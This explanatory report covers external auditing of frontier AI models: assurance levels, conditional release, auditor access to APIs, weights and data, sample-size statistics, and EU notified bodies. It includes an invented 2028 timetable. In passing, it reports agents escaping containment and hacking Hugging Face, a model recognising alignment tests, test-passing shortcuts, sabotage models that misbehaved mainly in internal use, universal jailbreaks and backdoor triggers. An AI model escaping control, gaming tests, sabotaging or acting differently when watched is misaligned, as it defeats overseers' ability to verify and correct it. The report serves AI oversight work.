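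AAL-4, very high assurance, assumes that a well-resourced company is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would make surprise inspections, check the hardware for alterations, destroying some samples in the process, and offer rewards to employees who reported hidden computing power. Only a new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography should defeat these measures. Brundage and colleagues envision using AAL-4 to, for example, verify an agreement between the United States and China. In January 2026 they called it infeasible and thought it might become feasible in late 2027 at the earliest.

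Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Neither level can rule out fraud, so a law requiring either would also need penalties for lying to the auditor. When a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. An audit lasting a few weeks can fit between the end of training and a launch, but one lasting many months would delay the launch considerably. AAL-2 would therefore be more practical as a continuing examination of the company, with a shorter check of each model before its release.

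### The verdict

Audit verdicts would be strictest if they followed medicines regulation, which the Ada Lovelace Institute drew on in *Safe before sale*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts the burden of proof on the company applying for approval. Under the same rule, a regulator could refuse the release of a foundation model because the evidence of its safety was too weak, even if no test had revealed a danger.

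The FDA also has an intermediate option called accelerated approval, which it grants to some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence. It requires further trials and can withdraw the approval if they fail to confirm the benefit. A conditional release of a model could restrict it to selected customers, keep certain tools switched off or require the developer to monitor for a particular kind of misuse. Conditions suit a model offered through an API better than one with published weights, where the choice is closer to simply allowing or refusing release.

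The mildest option is to publish the auditor's findings without letting the audit block the release. Customers, insurers and investors then decide how to respond. Illinois has chosen this approach. It is the easiest option to reconcile with Cotra's objection because it doesn't turn an uncertain judgement into a ban. However, a developer will hold back a release only if it fears the reaction, and this option does the least for people who never chose the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack that a model made easier.

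The comparison with medicines has limits. The FDA approves a fixed substance for a stated disease, so it can weigh benefit against harm in patients who have that disease. A foundation model has no single use for which its risks can be weighed, and its developer may alter it the following week. An unapproved drug also has little effect outside clinical trials, whereas a developer can keep using a refused model internally. The comparison is more helpful on who should decide whether a model is released. FDA reviewers examine the evidence, but the authority to refuse approval belongs to a public body that is accountable for its decision. A private AI auditor could likewise report its findings to a regulator, which would then permit, restrict or refuse the release. The auditor would not have to decide how much risk society should accept, and the developer would have an official decision to appeal.

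### Renewal after updates

Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). If each had needed a three-week audit, one team auditing them one at a time would have taken twelve weeks. Google would have had to hire several teams, release models more slowly, or argue that some of the four were not new models.

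A legal definition of a "new" model could cover too much or too little. Product names would not work as a test, because a company can keep an old name for a very different model. Counting only models trained from scratch would miss large improvements. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses, but their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5. Counting every change to the weights would include those improvements along with many trivial corrections, and it would still miss changes that leave the weights alone, such as giving the model a tool for running code.

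Brundage and colleagues propose letting audit findings expire when their conditions change. A certificate would name the model version, the safety settings and the means of access, and a material change in any of these would suspend or downgrade the certificate until the auditor had reviewed the change. They admit that there is no consensus on how large a change in capability should count as material. Until there is, a regulator could require a short standard test after every change in weights or tools, and a new audit if the result changed by more than a stated amount or crossed one of the developer's own safety limits.

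Different parts of a company also change at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing releases, training runs and incidents as they happen, and monitoring the API's behaviour automatically and continuously. An auditor could then handle four releases in seven weeks more easily, because it would not have to study the company from scratch for each one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a similar, voluntary plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

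An incident can also show that an earlier verdict was wrong, if the law counts it as an incident. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California found the hack did not meet the threshold for reporting under SB 53. A renewal rule with the same threshold would have left the certificate in force.

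### An illustration: one model, January to July 2028

The following timetable is invented, as are the law, the company (Fellside AI) and its model (Tarn 2). The law covers every new model from a developer near the frontier. It requires a yearly AAL-2 review of the company and an AAL-1 audit of each model, and a regulator decides whether the model can be released.

| Date in 2028 | What happens |
|---|---|
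| 10 January | Fellside notifies the regulator that it will train Tarn 2 with about 6 × 10^25 operations. A 10^26 trigger would have exempted the model. The auditor's review of the company from October 2027 is still valid. |
| 6 March | The first stage of training ends. The loss is lower than Fellside predicted, so the auditor books more cybersecurity specialists. |
| 3 April | Training ends. Fellside keeps Tarn 2 out of its own research for ten days while the auditor runs a quick set of tests. |
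| 13 April | Fellside's engineers begin to use the model, and the full audit starts. |
| 27 April | With better tools and more attempts than Fellside had allowed, the auditor gets Tarn 2 to complete a cyberattack that it had failed in the company's own tests. |
| 8 May | The auditor reports that Fellside ran every test in its policy, but that the hacking test was too weak to support the company's conclusion. |
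| 15 May | The regulator permits release through the API, without the tool that runs code, and forbids publication of the weights. |
| 12 June | Fellside submits a new filter and asks to add the tool. This changes a condition of the certificate, so the auditor repeats the cybersecurity tests but not the rest. |
| 19 June | The filter stops the attack, and the regulator permits the tool. |
| 24 July | Fellside updates the weights. The standard test shows no significant gain, and the certificate carries over to the new version. |

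After training ended, the audit delayed the basic product by six weeks and the code tool by eleven. If the law had allowed only approval or refusal, with no conditional release, customers would have had nothing until 19 June. If it had required only publication of the findings, Fellside could have launched the model with the tool on 3 April, and its customers would have read about the weakness five weeks later.

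## Access to the API, the model and the data

Auditors can find only the problems their access lets them look for. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026, METR investigated, and three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that this was the only outside investigation. The investigation covered seven questions agreed in advance, and the researchers could not query the main model involved in the attack. A law that only entitled auditors to "access" might permit an arrangement this narrow. A stricter law would list what the developer must provide.

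### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The text passes through many layers of the network, and each layer turns it into a new set of numbers, called activations. The model uses the last set to calculate a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one.

With black-box access, an auditor sends text and reads the replies. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as token probabilities. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the whole model, including its weights, activations and gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a weight would alter the output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which is information about how the company built and tested the model, such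 as its code, training data and internal test results.

Researchers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify it as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues classify access to the model's written reasoning as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues classify it as grey-box. A statute that promised "grey-box access" would therefore leave room for argument about what the auditor should get.

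Charnock and colleagues define three access levels (ALs) by combining three things a developer can grant or withhold: access to the model, information about it, and time. These levels describe what an evaluator can use, whereas the AALs of Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence a reader can have in the findings.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
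| AL1 | Text queries, written reasoning, versions from earlier in training, versions without refusals or filters | System prompt, topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance, the developer's statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also token probabilities, fine-tuning, sampling settings and the filters' responses | Also test methods and tool settings | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
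| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and the filters themselves | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, and full test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum under the code and think companies could clearly provide AL2. As of January 2026, they had found no case in which an outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model. Yet they suggest AL3 when the release decision depends on the evaluation, which would be every case under a strict pre-market audit. Such a law would have to either require a level of access that no outside evaluator is known to have tried on a closed commercial model, or allow release decisions to rest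 on weaker evidence.

### What the auditor needs from the API

The auditor should test a fixed version of the model, identical to the one the developer will sell. OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final launch candidates. Early versions let the auditor start sooner, but only tests of the final one show what customers will get. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change considerably during a 20-day evaluation. A developer could guard against this by recording a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight does, and letting the auditor compare it with the hash of the released model. The auditor would also need to confirm that the company's servers were running that file, with the same filters and tools. Keeping the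 old version available after an update lets others repeat the tests.

High query limits let the auditor look for rare failures, and long tasks need a large token budget for each attempt. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by UK AISI in which models attacked a simulated computer network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million, so an auditor with the smaller budget would have underestimated the danger. The harness, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work, also affects the result. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's cyber tests when its harness condensed earlier steps while preserving the important details. An auditor therefore needs the developer's best harness, or the guidance to build an equivalent.

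Token probabilities reveal tendencies that seldom show in a model's replies. If a model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times in 10,000 and otherwise begins its reply with "Sure", an auditor who reads only the replies would probably need thousands of attempts to notice. An auditor with access to the probabilities can see the chance of "Sure" in a single query, but must still check whether a harmful answer would follow.

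A model's written reasoning can reveal why it behaved well. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, so it did not seem to be sandbagging. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition. Apollo could not have learned this from the answers alone. The absence of such signs is weaker evidence, because models can leave things out of their written reasoning. Casper and colleagues note that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how the models reached them.

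Full records of a model's actions can correct overestimates of its abilities. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tests by exploiting shortcuts, and without those successes the estimate fell to about six hours.

An auditor needs versions with reduced safeguards to distinguish what a model can do from what its developer lets it do. If the ordinary version refuses to help design a pathogen, the auditor can't tell whether it is able to. A "helpful-only" version, without the training that produces refusals, shows what a user might obtain if the safeguards failed. The auditor also needs to switch individual filters on and off to learn which one stops an attack. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given government institutes in Britain and the United States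 several versions of their filters, along with details such as known weaknesses.

Auditors can find more if they can fine-tune the model, because training can hide an ability without removing it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. Such a test shows what any user could do if the developer plans to publish the weights or sell fine-tuning as a service, and what a thief could do with stolen weights if it doesn't. The developer should share its fine-tuning code and settings, which may have taken weeks or months to get right.

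Auditors also need enough time to use the access they are given. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they mainly find the obvious problems. They would also struggle to use extra documents in that time.

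The developer should not be able to read the auditor's prompts, at least until the audit ends, because it could use them to train the model to pass. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the developer can neither observe nor influence. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tried such an environment with Anthropic and UK AISI, using secure enclaves. These are sealed areas of a chip where each side can add material that the other cannot see. So far the partners have used it only on small models not in commercial service.

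The auditor needs legal permission to do things a developer's terms of service normally forbid, such as trying to extract instructions for a weapon. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours that apply only if the auditor follows established good practice, so a careless or malicious tester would remain liable. With that protection, an auditor can report on the worst attacks it can devise, including those the developer would not tolerate.

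### How many queries are enough

If an auditor sends a model *n* independent harmful requests and the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it refuses them all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

After 300 queries without a failure, the auditor can rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100 with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 queries without a failure, and 1 in a million takes three million. If the auditor sees one failure in 30,000 queries, the upper bound rises to about 1 in 6,300. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 again would require about 47,000 queries in total, with no second failure.

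A commercial API can easily handle 30,000 short queries over 20 business days, or 1,500 a day. But 30,000 attempts at a long task would consume three trillion tokens if each attempt used 100 million. Even a failure rate bound of 1 in 10,000 may be too weak for a popular product, because the model could still fail 1,000 times a day if users sent ten million similar requests daily.

The calculation also assumes that each query is a separate random draw from the requests the model will receive in use. Auditors rarely work that way. They might write 300 basic requests and use software to produce 100 versions of each. Survey statisticians would estimate the effective number of queries as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the total number of queries, *m* is the number of versions of each request and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how similarly the model responds to those versions. If *ρ* is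 0.1, the 30,000 queries provide about as much information as 2,750 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 920. If all the versions of a request always produce the same result, the bound is 1 in 100.

Attackers violate the assumption even more. They reword their requests after each refusal, keep whatever works and share it. OpenAI reports that UK AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an attack pattern that elicited forbidden cyber content for all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. Once such a pattern circulates, the failure rate on ordinary harmful requests is almost useless for estimating the risk. Backdoors are even harder to find. If someone has trained a model to misbehave when it sees a secret phrase, millions of random queries will probably miss the phrase, but anyone who knows it can trigger the behavior every time. The auditor should therefore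 state which kinds of request the bound covers and report the results of deliberate attacks separately.

### The case against relying on replies alone

Casper and colleagues argue that no finite number of black-box queries can guarantee anything about a model without further assumptions, because the auditor may have asked the wrong questions. The auditor also cannot tell from the replies which part of a system caused a failure, so a developer may train the model to handle the reported examples without fixing the cause.

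White-box access lets an auditor's software use gradients to find which changes to a prompt would make a harmful reply more likely, and so improve an attack step by step. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that no person would think to try. Casper and colleagues also describe latent-space attacks, which alter the model's activations directly. If the model still behaves safely under these attacks, the auditor has more reason for confidence in it.

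Activations can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for differences. White-box access also lets the auditor train a small classifier to tell from the activations whether the user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information.

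Much of this evidence comes from image classifiers and language models with published weights. Gradient methods are harder to apply to text because a word cannot change by a tiny amount as a pixel can. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. Researchers used open models to develop some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, then tried them on the closed models. Auditors can do the same without the developer's help, though less efficiently than if they had the closed model's gradients.

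Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need at least black-box access. Such access works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks for the developer, and gives results that reflect how the system behaves in practice, whereas a latent-space attack may produce activations that no real prompt would cause. Their position is compatible with the view that some audits need more than black-box access, but they leave open which audits those are.

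In a 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues, teams searched a language model for a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the weights and training data found the objective, and the team limited to the API did not. The result supports giving auditors deeper access for at least this purpose. However, it doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference, and one team's failure is weak evidence that the task was impossible through an API.

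### What access is worth, compared with data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues studied how much access an audit needs, and whether more queries or computing power could make up for less access. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns to perform an audit task from information about the target model. They varied the depth of access, the number of queries, and the size of the probe, which stood for computing power. They ran each combination 64 times with different random starting points. The lowest level of access gave the probe only the target's output. Higher levels added the target's raw scores or token probabilities, and then its hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

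The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a hiring model gives men an average score of 0.6 and women 0.5, the gap is 0.1. The targets were 1,650 small classifiers, and the probe saw between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small benefit of deeper access makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of the outputs, and the auditor mainly needs enough of them to calculate reliable averages.

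The second task was to catch a developer that falsified the model's responses. When asked for the model's response to one input, the simulated developer sometimes returned the model's response to a similar input that produced the opposite prediction. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small classifiers and scored the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen falsified response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

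With predictions alone, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. With this extra access, more queries helped up to about 100 per model. The result matters for the demand for a fixed version, because an auditor who sees only outputs may be unable to tell whether they come from the right model and input. A determined developer could also falsify the internal numbers, though Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder across many layers.

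Only the third task used language models. The probe had to detect lies by four models with published weights and 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, the models had received instructions to deceive and then answered incorrectly about statements they otherwise judged correctly. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table gives average AUROC scores.

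| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer thus did slightly better than one given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Each further layer raised the score by 0.01 or less, and with 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised it by at most 0.035. For this task, a developer worried about secrecy could reveal the layer nearest the output and withhold the rest with little effect on the audit. These figures are averages, however, and results differed widely between models. Using only the text of replies, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, and on Mistral's model extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

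The probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, models gave a different answer under pressure to avoid harm than they gave in neutral conditions. Scores for two models in that setting fell to 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Training the probes on more data often made them worse at detecting new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which would be missing when a model lies for other reasons. An auditor with full access could therefore report an excellent score and still miss lies that a model tells without being instructed to.

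The first two tasks used classifiers with only five inputs and three small hidden layers, so their results cannot be used to set requirements for a frontier model. The third used much larger models, but it relied on a benchmark with labelled lies, which a real auditor would seldom have. None of the tasks involved dangerous capabilities. The experiment shows that the best mix of resources depends on the question, and that a law that specifies the depth of access but ignores query limits and computing power could leave the auditor without enough of what it most needs. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful that one resource can substitute for another, because a backdoor may be very hard to find from replies even for an evaluator with the full dataset.

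### Training data and internal records

Documentation gives the auditor claims to check. It should cover where the training data came from, what the developer filtered out, how much of the data was synthetic, and who rated the model's answers during training. If the raters were unrepresentative of the public, the auditor knows to test for particular biases. Charnock and colleagues propose several levels of disclosure, starting with a list of included and excluded topics. Deeper levels add the share of "dual-use" material, such as biology useful for both medicine and terrorism, and an estimate of how much of it got past the filters. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that had gone beyond the first level.

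An auditor can use a search tool to check whether the training data contained specific items, such as a dangerous laboratory protocol that the company said it had removed, or the questions in a safety test, whose answers the model may have memorised. The search should also find close variants, since reworded questions in the data can also make a test's results unreliable.

Random sampling can find material that nobody thought to search for and estimate how common a problem is. The auditor must draw the sample, because a developer could choose clean examples. By the 3/*n* rule, if 3,000 randomly drawn documents contain no abusive material, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 documents in the dataset do. A dataset of a billion documents could still contain almost a million abusive ones. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content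 that earlier users of widely used datasets had overlooked.

Some questions require an inspection on the developer's premises. An auditor there can trace data from its source through the filters to the training run, and compare the files with the run's records to confirm that the company used the dataset it disclosed. The auditor can also ask the engineers to explain gaps in the paperwork.

Evaluation logs show how the developer reached its conclusions. Transcripts may show that a model failed a hacking test because it lacked a necessary tool or refused to try, which a summary could leave out. The logs can also show whether the developer reported only its best results. Outsiders have sometimes received much less. For one evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a statement that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. This was better than nothing, but METR had to trust OpenAI's reading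 of its own evidence.

Deployment logs record what the model did outside the test, where it may behave differently. Anthropic, for example, trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data. The models generally did so only during Anthropic's internal use, so an auditor with an ordinary API account might have seen nothing wrong. A new model has no customer logs before release, but the developer may have records of internal use or a limited trial, and logs from the previous model show what users are likely to ask. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose random samples of logs themselves, to make selective disclosure easier to detect.

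### Copying, trade secrets and privacy

Developers have security reasons to be careful about outside access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven risks, including theft of the model, reconstruction of the methods behind it, stolen passwords, and accounts that stay open after the work ends. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert drew on 39 experts, including staff of AI companies, for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Google supported the project.

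The examples given by Hurel and colleagues vary in their relevance to audits. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A developer would fear a similar leak from an audit. OpenAI has alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek copied its models by collecting large numbers of replies, a method called distillation, but this concerns an API that was already open to customers. Another example is a former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are not necessarily specific to evaluators and that some of the threats remain hypothetical.

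The weights can stay on the developer's servers during an audit. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor writes a program, the developer runs it on the model, and the auditor receives the results. The auditor could develop the program on a mock model first. Limits on what the auditor can export are still necessary, because researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a commercial model's size and architecture, and certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the weights. The limits therefore need to cover more than copying the weights, while still letting the auditor export some of the internal results that white-box access is meant to provide.

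For the most sensitive material, auditors can work in a secure room at the company, using the company's monitored computers. Other industries already allow similar kinds of controlled access. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear facilities. Companies considering a merger often use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. An AI auditor could similarly split the work so that no one person sees both the training methods and the security plans, and could close each account automatically on a set date.

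Auditors can also remember trade secrets and reveal them, especially if they later work for a rival. Confidentiality agreements, professional penalties and separate teams for competing clients reduce this risk. Casper and colleagues observe that companies already accept a similar risk from their own employees, whom rivals regularly try to recruit and who may take more knowledge with them than auditors do.

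Privacy is a separate problem, because the people in the training data and user conversations have not agreed to an audit. The auditor can often run a search on the company's computers and take away only the counts. Where someone must read the conversations, a small random sample with names removed would expose less than a copy of the logs. Cryptographic tools called zero-knowledge proofs can also show that a statement about data is true without revealing the data. According to Charnock and colleagues, such tools still need to become more efficient for very large computations.

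An audit can also create new dangers. A helpful-only model might assist a malicious evaluator with a cyberattack, and a model under test might reach real computers if it has internet access. OpenAI has said it would review how it handles requests for lowered safeguards and internet access, including rules for isolating and stopping the tests. Such controls can make it hard to keep the auditor's prompts secret, since a company that watches for misuse may also see them. To solve this, an independent custodian could hold the full logs, alert the company only to specified dangers, and release the rest after the audit.

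Auditors and developers will sometimes disagree about whether a request for access is necessary or too risky. Casper and colleagues call for a process in which the developer can object and someone else decides, and Brundage and colleagues want rapid, independent mediation. Decisions would have to be quick, because a two-week dispute would take up half of a 20-business-day audit.

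## Notified bodies and accredited auditors

Before a developer gives an auditor access to its weights and internal records, somebody should check that the auditor is competent and independent. The European Union has long done this for notified bodies, the private firms that examine lifts, medical devices and other risky products. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, gives notified bodies a role for a few kinds of AI system but not for foundation models.

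### How the EU checks a product before sale

EU product laws set goals and leave the technical detail to standards. The law on lifts, for example, requires a device that stops the car from falling freely, but does not say how to build one. Experts at the European standards organisations write specifications and test methods for meeting these goals. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to such a document in the EU's Official Journal, the document becomes a harmonised standard. Authorities must presume that a product built to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. A manufacturer may use a different method, but has to show that the product satisfies the law.

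A firm that wants to become a notified body applies to a public authority in its own country, which examines its staff, procedures and independence. The country then notifies the Commission and the other member states, hence the name. Under the AI Act, they have two weeks to object if the firm holds an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other evidence. Once designated, the firm can work for clients throughout the EU.

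The manufacturer normally chooses a notified body, pays it and submits the product's technical documentation, sometimes with a sample. The body checks them against the legal requirements, asks for more tests if necessary, and issues or refuses a certificate. With the certificate, the manufacturer can sign a declaration of compliance and add the CE mark. The notified body returns for periodic audits and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. Public inspectors, called market surveillance authorities, also check goods on sale and can order a recall. If a notified body does poor work, the authority that designated it can restrict or cancel its designation.

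### Which AI systems need a notified body

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. Most of these are used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets credit. Others are safety components of products, such as medical devices, that other laws require an outside body to check. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, provide for human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure enough for its purpose.

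Annex VI sets out the procedure for self-assessment, which the Act calls internal control and which involves no outside party. The developer checks its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. It then compares the technical documentation with the legal requirements and confirms that it developed the system as documented.

Under Annex VII, a notified body examines both the quality management system and the AI system's documentation. It can see the training and test data, and if the developer's tests do not satisfy it, it runs its own. If other ways of checking prove insufficient, it can request access to the trained model, including its parameters. Outside evaluators of frontier models have rarely had this white-box access. If the system fails the assessment because of its training data, the developer must retrain it before applying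 again.

Article 43 determines which procedure applies.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems: remote identification, categorisation of people, emotion recognition | The developer, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other Annex III uses, such as hiring, education, credit and border control | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
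| Safety components of products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024) explains that the developer of a biometric system can choose between the two procedures if it has applied harmonised standards, but must use Annex VII if no such standards exist. Outside assessment is therefore mandatory until there is an agreed way to test a system. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*.

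The dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lawmakers postponed the rules, most of which would have applied from August 2026, because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. Under the regulation, a company that lawfully starts selling a high-risk system before the relevant date can generally keep selling it without an assessment until it changes the design significantly.

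To increase the number of assessors, the Omnibus lets firms already designated under product laws, such as those for medical devices, assess AI in those products if authorities have checked the firms' independence and competence. These firms must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Where the product law allows it, one application can cover both laws.

The Omnibus also affects companies that build products on their own foundation models. If such a product is high-risk and needs an outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is now responsible for that assessment. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf but is paid directly by the developer. The developer apparently does not select the body, so it cannot seek out a lenient one. The rule covers few products, mainly biometric systems, because national authorities remain responsible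 for most AI in medical devices and other regulated goods.

A notified body assesses the finished system, not the model inside it. The Omnibus lists codes that define what each notified body may assess. One code covers generative AI systems, including those based on general-purpose models, and a notified body uses it together with a code for biometric systems or for a type of product. The list has no code for a model on its own.

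### The separate path for general-purpose models

The AI Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and does not require them to be certified. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which the Act presumes to pose "systemic risk". Developers of these models must evaluate them (including by adversarial testing), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They can do the testing themselves and do not need anyone's approval to release a model.

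The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough to establish it. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or by other means. The Commission can then require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers resemble those of a market surveillance authority more than those of a notified body, because the developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing the model.

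The provisions for outside evaluation are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025. According to *AI Audits*, a 2025 memo comparing EU and US rules, developers following the code should include the results of independent external evaluations and security reviews in a report on each model, or explain why there are none. Under the code's appendix on external evaluators, these evaluators should be qualified and work without interference. A developer can do without them if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if the developer searched early enough and found nobody suitable.

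The developer chooses the evaluator and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Most leading developers have signed the code of practice, because the Commission accepts it as a way of showing compliance with Articles 53 and 55. But the code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity.

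Lawmakers considered stronger provisions in 2023. In June, the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position that would have required developers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. It mentioned involving independent experts as a suitable way to do this and to evaluate the models. In the autumn, negotiators discussed a tiered scheme in which the most capable models would have undergone regular outside vetting, including attacks by approved red teams.

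France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper that November. They wanted to regulate the uses of AI and have foundation model developers follow codes of conduct, without sanctions at first. One concern was that strict rules would burden young European developers such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The December compromise kept binding duties for the largest models but dropped compulsory outside vetting. The Act's preamble refers to internal or independent external testing, "as appropriate". Even Parliament's version would not have made a developer pass an outside audit, since it gave the use of independent experts only as an example of a suitable method and set no pass mark.

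### What a notified body for foundation models would need

EU lawmakers could extend the notified-body system to foundation models, and the logic of Article 43 supports doing so. If a face recognition system needs third-party assessment when there are no harmonised standards, it is odd that a far more general model does not. But the lack of standards is also the main practical obstacle. If notified bodies had only the term "systemic risk" to apply, each would have to set its own pass mark, and some might set easier ones than others.

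Standards organisations are already late with documents for systems much narrower than foundation models. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed standards for auditing AI can do harm, because inconsistent and outdated documents multiply. The paper notes that in less than a year ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to interpret and create images. In early 2023, programmers released AutoGPT, which used several instances of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Previous audits had not tested for this ability, because people assumed that a model that only produced text could not have it.

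Manheim and colleagues want a permanent board that keeps revising the audit methods and examines the whole development process as well as the finished model. If the methods change often, a developer might design a model to pass one set of tests and find others in force when it applies. Dividing the rules by how fast they need to change could limit this problem. The law would name the risks, a harmonised standard would describe how to run and report a test, and a board would update the list of tests and limits every few months, with notice.

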